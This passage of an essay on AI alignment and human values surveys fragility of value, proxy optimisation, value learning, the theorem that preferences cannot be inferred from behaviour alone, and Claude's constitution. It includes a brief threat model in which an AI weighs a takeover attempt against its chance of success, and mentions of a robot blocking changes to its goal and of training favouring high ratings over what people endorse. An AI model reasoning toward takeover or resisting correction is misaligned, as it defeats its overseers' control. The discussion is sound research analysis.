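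Yudkowsky's later version of the proposal, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, covers only what most existing people would predictably want in common after this extrapolation. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips. This makes the plan less vulnerable to disagreement, but if people agreed on little else, the AI would prevent disasters and leave most other questions to people.

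The plan also faces the circularity that troubled Carlsmith, because the AI is meant to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. Yudkowsky says the AI can start by asking what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, but not what they would choose if they were wiser. It can then use the resulting definition to ask again, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. Somebody still has to write the first definition. Yudkowsky accepts that different first definitions might lead to different stable answers, and he does not mind as long as the result is a good place to live.

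### Choosing to become someone else

People sometimes make choices that will change their values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual way of weighing outcomes fails for some of these choices. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and changes what she cares about. Having a child may do both. A woman who has no children cannot learn just by imagining it how much she would value being a parent, and if she has a child, she will judge the result by preferences she does not have now.

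Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is wonderful and that you cannot understand until you try. Their testimony is hard to use because, as vampires, they might enjoy things that you would hate to enjoy. Paul suggests that a person can still choose such an experience rationally if she does so to discover what it is like and who she will become, because she then has a reason based on what she already values. But this gives little guidance to someone who does not particularly want to discover a new self.

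Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). Suppose a student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She does not yet love it as she hopes to, but she is trying to acquire a new value rather than just get a good mark. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that the student recognises it as incomplete and expects to understand it better later. Each stage of her education gives her a slightly better grasp of why music is worth loving.

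Callard's account explains how someone could rationally work towards a value that her present values do not fully support. It differs from Carlsmith's picture because the student is trying to get something right and might fail. This part of the account is open to doubt, because a recruit to a cult may have the same experience of dimly seeing something that becomes clearer with practice. We need a view about whether music and the cult are worth loving before we can say that the student is learning and the recruit is being misled.

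In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) tries to keep ordinary decision theory and add a person's other selves to it. For each way her life might go, he takes a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves would assign to it. He holds that she should choose the option for which the expected value of this average is highest.

His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and the conservation job would suit her better. Her current utility is 3 for the police and 5 for conservation. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will give that career a utility of 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same.

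Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α, which leaves 1 − α for her future self. The police career is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7. The police career is worth 6.5 with equal weights, but only 4.4 if her present self has a weight of 0.8.

The answer depends on the exact utilities. Pettigrew first describes the police job as suiting her future values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, which does not sound like utilities of 10 and 5. If the future utility were 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self had a weight below 1/5.

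The method can handle some of the ignorance that worries Paul by treating a person's future values as uncertain. Suppose Aneri thinks there is only a 50% chance that the police would change her values, and that otherwise her utility for that career would stay at 3. With equal weights, the police career is worth 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.75, so she should choose conservation. She might base that 50% on what happened to other recruits. Paul objects that choosing one's life from statistics about other people leaves out one's own point of view.

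Aneri also has to measure her present and future utilities on the same scale. One suggestion is to give every self a utility of 0 for the worst outcome it can think of and 1 for the best. Pettigrew rejects this, because a man could then make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse and worse tortures. He concedes that his own method can give different advice if the same outcomes are described in more detail. He proposes adding detail until the descriptions include everything the person cares about.

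Another of his cases raises a harder question about the weights. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits two weeks, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she would not swap it for any other. Most people would say she should wait, whatever her future self would think. The weighted average gives the same answer only if her future attachment gets little weight, and the formula gives no reason why Deborah's later love should count for less than Aneri's later liking for police work.

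### Whether improvement needs a fixed standard

Someone who thinks the utility function is not up for grabs can ask what makes any of these changes an improvement. Yudkowsky similarly asks people who object that humans are too rotten for their extrapolated wishes to be worth following what they are comparing humans to. The critic must be able to imagine something nicer, and her standard for judging it nicer also comes from a human mind.

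Suppose Ben says that he is better off now that he values only pleasure. If he judges this by his earlier values, those values had authority over the change and he was not free to choose them. If he judges it by his current value, his approval means very little, since the brainwashed lover of paperclips can say the same. If the standard is independent of both, as Callard's account seems to require, then he discovers it through reflection rather than creating it.

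Carlsmith could reply that people can judge each change in their values by the values that stay the same, without any one value staying fixed forever. A woman with ten values might reconsider her attitude to ambition in light of the other nine, and next year reconsider her attitude to loyalty in the same way. This describes well how sensible people change their minds, and it shows that people can improve their values without having a complete utility function.

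But if she replaces one of her original values each year, she will have none of them left after ten years, even if her other nine values supported the change every time. Her first self might be appalled by the last one. She can say that each change was an improvement by the standards she had when she made it, but it doesn't follow that the ten changes together were an improvement. To judge that, she needs a standard that she held at both the beginning and the end, and the defender of the saying will answer that this standard, at least, was never up for grabs.

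## How much is lost when values are slightly wrong

Fragility of value is the thesis that a future shaped by values slightly different from ours could lose most of what we care about. A woman who replaces one of her ten values each year may barely notice the first change. She might mind more if a powerful machine had only nine of her ten values, because it could remake the world before anyone noticed what was missing.

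The complexity of human values is how long a description of them would have to be, and their fragility is how much goes wrong when that description contains a mistake. A four-digit code for a safe is simple but fragile, because three correct digits will not open the door. A novel is long but robust, since a few misprints hardly spoil it. If human values resemble the novel, they could be extremely complex and the builders of an AI could still make some mistakes without losing much. Defenders of the fragility thesis sometimes compare values to a telephone number instead, because a caller who gets one digit in ten wrong does not reach someone who is 90% like the friend she meant to call.

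### The mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky made the case for fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. He has also imagined a whole civilisation of aliens who lack only that value. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as though it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. Yet another makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last kind of mind is possible.

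He claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, not that every omission would. Elsewhere, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of values whose loss would remove most of the future's expected worth. He added that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only those few. If he is right, most of the danger lies in getting a few values wrong, and builders who got those right could perhaps survive mistakes in the others.

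Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored, even though boredom stops animals from wasting their time. His argument uses what AI researchers call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose a gambler has 1,000 plays on ten slot machines and does not know which pays best. She should try them all for a while and then stick with the best one. A mind that maximises expected utility would explore and then stop for the same reasons. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and most other minds would not.

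One commenter on the post doubted that so much detail was worth preserving. The chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with a formula of 8,000 parts, but anyone who lost the formula could write a new one if they still knew that its purpose was to win at chess. Someone else replied that if Deep Blue had loved each of the 8,000 parts for its own sake, replacing them would have been a disaster from its point of view. This is a good reply if people have many terminal values, but a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only one, can side with the first commenter.

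Yudkowsky also argues that valuable things exist because somebody who values them brings them about. A paperclip maximiser will not build a wonderful civilisation by accident. That is a strong reason to expect a bad future if nobody steers towards human values, but we cannot infer from it how much we would lose if the steering were slightly off.

### Adding values and multiplying them

The loss from leaving out a value depends on whether values add or multiply, as did Dai's argument about insatiable desires. Suppose 10 units of resources are to be divided among ten equally important goods, such as friendship, knowledge and novelty. The best plan gives each good one unit. An optimiser that ignores the tenth good divides everything equally among the other nine, giving each 10/9 units.

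If total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best plan scores 10. The optimiser's plan scores 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.49, which is 94.9% of the best score. If total value is instead the product of the ten amounts, the best plan scores 1 and the optimiser's plan scores 0, because one of its amounts is zero.

Yudkowsky's examples treat values as though they multiply, so that losing any one of them entirely would make the future worthless. This is plausible for consciousness, since it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth if nobody experienced anything. It is less plausible for humour, since a civilisation without jokes would have lost something, but few people would call it worthless. Human values probably multiply in some cases and add in others.

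The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose the optimiser includes the tenth good but gives it half its proper weight, by halving its square root in the sum or by raising its amount to the power ½ in the product. These are the shares of the best total that survive:

| | Values add | Values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser ignores the tenth good** | 94.9% | 0% |
| **Optimiser gives it half its weight** | 98.8% | 83.5% |

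So even when values multiply, underrating one good costs about a sixth of the total, whereas leaving it out costs everything.

Mistakes that stay small everywhere can do only limited harm. Suppose an AI's estimate of value is never wrong by more than e for any possible outcome. At worst, it overrates the outcome it ranks highest by e and underrates the best one by e, so the outcome it ranks highest is worth at most 2e less than the best. A catastrophe therefore requires an estimate that is badly wrong somewhere, probably in a situation unlike any that people have checked. For example, the optimiser that ignores the tenth good makes adequate estimates while the amount of that good stays near one unit, but its estimates are badly wrong when the amount reaches zero.

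However, an error can look small and still be larger than all the value at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a terminal goal with a large reward, M, or stay at an instrumental goal. After each visit to the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose each visit, including this wait, takes 100 steps, so that pursuing the terminal goal earns M/100 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 per step, the agent earns more by staying there forever and never reaches the terminal goal. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of M, but it is five times what the agent could really earn per step.

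### Optimising an incomplete goal

The ten-goods example assumes particular formulas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about goals that leave something out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

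If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible values may be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually drive the person's utility to that level or below, as long as some neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every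 method of optimising it. They show that diminishing returns, along with some technical conditions, are enough to make these sets compact.

The size of the loss depends on how low the neglected attribute can fall. Suppose a person cares about two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed zero, and her utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. The best state is x = y = 0, with a utility of −2. A robot that maximises only x will push y down to its floor. If the floor is −1, her utility ends at about −3.1, but if the floor is −5, it ends at about −148. In the ten-goods example, no amount can fall below zero, which is why adding square roots preserves 94.9% of the value without contradicting the theorem. The theorem is more worrying for attributes such as freedom from pain, since there is no obvious limit to how bad pain can get.

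Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first but later falls below its starting level. If no amount can be negative, utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero, which gives a total utility of 14.1. This 29% loss is serious but far from catastrophic.

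The theorem does not apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but gets some of the weights wrong. It also assumes that the goal never changes, an assumption the paper later drops by letting the person watch what the robot does and give it a new proxy at regular intervals. A perverse robot could still wreck an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain before she reacts, so her safest choice would be to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, and she always chooses a proxy of the attributes where extra resources would currently help her most, small enough steps will leave her better off. This works only if she reacts faster than the robot changes the world and the robot does not prevent her from changing its goal.

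Alternatively, the robot could leave every neglected attribute unchanged, so that any increase in a suitable proxy would be a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. If the person could combine both methods and chose her proxies well, the world would approach the best available state.

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* had made a similar point about telephone numbers. Someone who hears a 12-digit number once and writes it down from memory will probably get it wrong. She will do better if she writes each digit as she hears it, and better still if she can ask for corrections. One wrong digit still ruins the call, but these methods make an error much less likely.

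### A dispute about the examples

The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked how complex and fragile human values are. She observes that the usual examples of slightly wrong values leave out a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, which is like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A system that had learned from many real faces would probably make milder mistakes, and she expects the same of values learned from examples. Whether AI systems would come to hold such values is a separate question.

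Grace also thinks the examples assume that an AI takes over suddenly and then keeps the same values forever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct them faster than their influence grew. Corporations and political processes already serve aims that differ from most people's, and law and social pressure partly restrain them. Even if somewhat mistaken values became permanent, Grace suspects the result might still be a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

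A reviewer admired her post but thought the two sides were often arguing about different claims. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the values of whoever shapes the future change, so it depends on how they shape it. The same flawed goal might be disastrous in a machine that maximises it and fairly harmless in one that optimises mildly. So someone who expects one machine to take control overnight will call values fragile, while someone who expects many systems and steady correction will not, even if they agree completely about what people value. The reviewer added that Yudkowsky's original claim was about whatever goals steer the future, and did not depend on any particular way of building AI.

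Another participant objected that nobody has defined "slightly wrong". Two descriptions of human values might look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, or the reverse. This is a problem for Grace's optimism, because an error that is tiny by the machine's measure could leave out what we consider a whole value. The claim that any small error is fatal is equally vulnerable to this objection, because it also needs a measure of distance.

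### Other people's values

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument that value is fragile is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong utility function may rank things much as the right one does. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger range of options, where the two rankings may be unrelated. If so, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function will be no better, by the right one, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith warns that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the two functions diverge.

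If the argument works, it also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated one perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky thinks acting on such values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians want more happiness and less suffering, while negative utilitarians want only less suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. The economist Robin Hanson similarly objects that the argument applies to all our descendants.

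Someone who took the fragility of value seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future. She could not even trust herself a year from now, because a book or a love affair might change her values slightly by then. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view, but avoiding it requires giving up or weakening one of the assumptions that lead to it.

The hypothesis that people's values would converge after enough reflection is convenient but still needs a defence, according to Carlsmith. Ana and Ben, who began with the same values and ended with different ones, show how it could fail. People's selfish desires might also have a limit. Once people have everything they want for themselves and their families, they might devote the rest of the universe's resources to aims they share with others. But if that solves the problem for humans, builders could try to give an AI desires with a limit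 too.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the balance of power. In his view, the frightening step in these stories is when somebody, human or machine, becomes the unchecked ruler of the universe. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has that much power. He does not think dividing power is enough, since a world of competing staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers would have no dictator but would still be no good to us. People or machines with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they do not need to rule everything.

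A commenter on his essay went further and denied that adding powerful beings with different values is always bad for those already here. Population growth also adds such beings, but the commenter doubted that he would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though his share of power would be larger. He accepted that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

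Yudkowsky could also reply that nearly everyone has some sympathy, gets bored and is conscious, so perhaps people mostly differ about values whose loss would matter less. This would explain why a future run by decent strangers seems very valuable to most of us. It would also mean that many small differences in values are not ruinous.

Carlsmith has since separated fragility from the claim that reflection leads people to different values. He defines fragility as the claim that a future optimised intensely for one set of values will be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. This could be true even if nearly everyone converged on the same values, and it would then give people no reason to fear one another. Some values are not fragile in this sense. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a universe full of them, and someone who cares only about preventing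 suffering may find such a universe acceptable. An agent with even a little concern for what others want might also set aside enough resources to satisfy them.

He also points out that fragility applies in both directions, since a future under human control may be nearly worthless to an AI with slightly different values. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 1 to a successful takeover and 0 to a failed attempt. If it assigns 0.01 to a future under human control, it will prefer to attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If a modest share of resources in that future would give it a utility of 0.99, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. So builders who cannot get an AI's values exactly right might still make it much safer by making those values easy to satisfy.

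### Good futures that fall far short

The worry about fragility can also apply to futures that seem to have gone well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask what share of such futures would come close to the best that humanity could achieve. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, and they set the value of extinction at zero. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, which means that getting it for certain would be at least as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction soon.

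"No Easy Eutopia" describes a society of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Such a society could still have serious flaws. If value grows with the number of happy lives, a civilisation confined to our solar system might achieve less than a billionth of what a galaxy could hold. People might own conscious software and treat it far worse than they should. Or they might give such software the vote and lose control to a fast-growing digital majority, which would be a catastrophe if human values matter in some special way.

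People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. At present, money, health and education help people whether well-being is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having goods such as knowledge and friendship. A much more advanced society could design beings who had any one of these three without the others, so it could lose most of what matters by acting on a mistaken theory. Everyone might approve of the result and never notice the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that serious moral mistakes often go unnoticed, and give slavery as a historical example and the treatment of tens of billions of farmed animals as a present one.

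Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 90% on each, its future has only about 35% of the best possible value. A mostly great future would require more than 93% on each. If the factors were averaged instead, the same society would score 90%, so this argument, like the ten-goods example, depends on how the factors combine. They also examine a range of moral theories and conclude that most plausible ones are hard to satisfy.

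If they are right, we should turn down many futures that seem wonderful, even if they were guaranteed, for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit this isn't intuitively obvious. By their definition of value, anyone who refuses the gamble considers the wonderful future at least 60% as good as the near-best one, so if many people refused it, that would be evidence against their view. They could answer that people find it hard to imagine how much better a vast future might be than a large one.

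*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model because its factors run only from just above zero to one, which leaves out futures worse than extinction. Such futures do not seem hard to bring about. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive value and the future would count as good. The critique also argues that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving to reach it. For example, 200 factors at 80% each give a product of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Such a figure is hard to trust because nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent.

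In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction even if all its harm and pain were removed. His worry is therefore milder than Yudkowsky's worry about a universe of paperclips, which would contain nobody to enjoy it. The society of a hundred billion happy people might fall just as far short of the best future and still be one that most people today would be delighted to leave to their grandchildren.

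## Whether machines can learn values that nobody can write down

A machine meant to bring about a good future needs a test for telling good futures from bad ones. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thought, nobody can write that test by hand. Nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in photographs either, but programs learn to do it from examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made this comparison in a 2017 research agenda and proposed that machines learn human values from data.

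Complexity still seemed to make the task hard. If people have many independent values, a learner that gets some of them right cannot infer the rest from those, and each value is another chance to make a mistake. Since then, language models have learned from vast amounts of human text, much of it about what people want and what they think is wrong.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He argued as follows:

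1. MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and the complexity of value was one of their main reasons.
2. When people ask GPT-4 moral questions, it usually gives reasonable answers. It also tends to do what people mean and not just what they literally say.
3. A program that asks such a model whether an outcome is good could soon serve as the function.
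4. So this part of alignment is easier than MIRI expected.

For the first step, Barnett cites a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because his instruction leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Barnett argues that a machine could understand human values and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives answers that people can read and use. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about what people value, or that MIRI expected advanced machines to misunderstand people.

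His strongest argument is about timing. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Anyone who believed that would expect machines to understand human values only when they were almost too powerful to correct. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. AI developers therefore have a tool that the older arguments assumed they would not have.

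### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied, and repeated in his later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that the difficulty lies in what a machine wants, not in what it understands. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but bearing friction is not what prevents anyone from building one. MIRI's agenda had illustrated the gap between knowing and caring with contraception, which people use even though they understand why sex evolved.

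Another critic pointed out that a program that dialled a random telephone number and asked whoever answered what was good could also be very short. Nobody thinks such a program would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes it. This is an advantage only if the system acts on the model's judgement, and Yudkowsky thinks getting it to do so is the hard part.

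A year later, Barnett put his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he said, many people expected an AI to pursue a subtly mistaken goal to its logical extreme, but language models generally carry out instructions as people intend them. This is evidence of more than understanding, since a system could understand an instruction without following it. However, the evidence comes mostly from tasks whose results people could check. A machine with quite different aims might behave equally well in those tasks, and a function that rates familiar outcomes correctly may fail on strange ones, as an incomplete proxy does.

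A model's answers may not even fit a single utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models' estimates of what a given person would pay for things. If a model estimates that she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. People's own choices and prices conflict too, so this does not show that models fall below Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgement. But inconsistency matters more in a function that a powerful machine will maximise than in a friend's advice.

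### Values as a natural concept

A more hopeful view is that human values are a concept that learners form naturally. Different minds that study the same world may arrive at many of the same concepts, such as trees and temperature, because these summarise it efficiently. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it extends to human values, a system that learned about people would form a concept of those values without being specifically taught it, and a little further training might be enough to make them the system's goal.

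This is compatible with the complexity of value, because a concept can be natural without having a short definition. A full description of cats would be long, but a learner given enough photographs soon groups the cats together. Similarly, keeping track of what people want helps a system predict what they will write.

Training would not necessarily select the right concept. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post argued that the result depends on how hard the intended goal is to pick out compared with its rivals. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, it takes 20 bits to pick out "what people would endorse on reflection" and 15 bits to pick out "what people will rate highly". If each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging from training, the goal of high ratings starts out 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. With a better model, the two goals might take only 12 and 7 bits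 to pick out, but the goal of high ratings would still start out 32 times as likely.

Examples can separate the two goals only where the goals disagree, as when a false answer would fool the person rating it. People are also most likely to label those cases wrongly. So the hypothesis gives a reason to expect that the right concept will be available, but much less reason to expect that a system will adopt it.

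### What behaviour cannot reveal

Before language models, the main plan for learning values was to watch what people did and infer the reward they were pursuing, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. People make systematic mistakes, so the learner has to work out both what someone wants and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner cannot tell the two apart using behaviour alone.

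They describe a person using three things. Her policy, π, states what she does in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair of planner and reward fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows her whole policy, so it has nothing more to gain by watching her. Their argument has four steps:

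1. For every policy and every reward function, some planner fits. It can simply ignore the reward and always produce that policy. So her behaviour does not rule out any reward function.
2. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. But any pair that fits contains enough information to produce her policy, since running p on R does so. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
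3. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else, and adds a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. According to that pair, she has never made a mistake.
4. A reasonable pair has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair would have to give the size of each effect. This takes information that the policy does not contain, so the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

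The third step depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes.

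If they are right, more data will not help. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so a reasonable pair that is 100 bits longer than an absurd one starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Both pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, so observing more of it cannot reduce the gap.

The smallest example needs only one choice. A woman can have tea or coffee, and she takes tea. Three explanations fit:

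| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | She takes | A helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully rational** | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| **Fully anti-rational** | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| **Ignores rewards** | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The anti-rational woman always picks the action with the lowest reward. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every situation. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish these pairs either.

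Asking the woman whether she likes tea will not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always acts against her own reward, she will say that she likes tea when she dislikes it.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine learning human values needs some of these assumptions too.

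A common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose what is better for them but make random errors. The probability of an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If tea is better than coffee by one unit and β is 1, a person takes tea about 73% of the time. She would do the same if coffee were better by one unit and β were −1, so researchers can infer from her choices that tea is better for her only because they assume that β is positive.

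*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to AI. It uses fifteen choice tests to estimate a model's preferences and errors together, assuming that the model chooses by a Boltzmann rule with occasional random lapses. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well that rule describes the model's choices.

The rule is often wrong for people. If a man keeps smoking and keeps regretting it, his errors all go in one direction, and a learner that expects random errors will conclude that he prefers to smoke. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A learner could then give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, which explains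 biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

An observer could also try to infer an agent's values from its internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions call, but their reasoning reveals different aims. To recognize those aims, an observer has to know what each part of Alice's thinking refers to, which is much harder with a brain or a neural network than with a program whose variables have descriptive names.

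Human text offers a partial way around the theorem. It is full of remarks such as "he wants to stop smoking but can't", in which people apply shared assumptions that a language model can learn to apply as they do. The model's designers still have to assume that such remarks are good evidence of what people want, and no amount of text can prove that they are. This assumption is hard to reject, since nearly everyone relies on it in dealing with others. It will be least helpful where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as hedonists and pluralists do.

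### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from values such as humour, beauty and honesty. They hold that alignment researchers should therefore aim for machines to learn those concepts and how people apply them, rather than the preferences themselves. A preference ranks one option above another but does not include the reason. Two people may prefer the same film, one because it is funny and the other because it is beautiful, and a machine given only their ranking cannot predict which film each would choose next.

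People also cannot always rank their options, as with the graduate torn between medicine and music, but a utility function gives every option a score and so ranks them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade quality against cost.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that general-purpose systems be aligned with the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system help negotiate those standards. This approach also deals with users whose preferences are unacceptable, since a good assistant does not help with everything its user wants.

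An assistant that simply maximised its score would not meet such a standard. If it earned 10 points for each easy request it completed and 4 for each hard one, it would have a reason to persuade people to make easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it no preference between sequences of instructions, so that it tries to do well at whatever people ask. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

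A role is an easier target than the whole of human values, because a good assistant does not need to know what the best possible future is. But it still must know what its user wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an act is helpful involves estimating someone's goals. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described therefore remains, on a smaller scale.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on AI systems being motivated to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, and much less on their wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. These motivations need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever a system actually meets such an opportunity. If this is right, builders could make a safe system without capturing most of what people value. The system would still have to recognise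 rogue behaviour in unfamiliar forms and reject it even when nobody was watching.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to convey values to its Claude models in prose. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, and several Claude models also contributed. Carlsmith is the philosopher who doubted that idealised selves could settle what people should value. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document in training to generate examples and rank responses. The constitution mostly sets out principles and the reasons for them, but includes some fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

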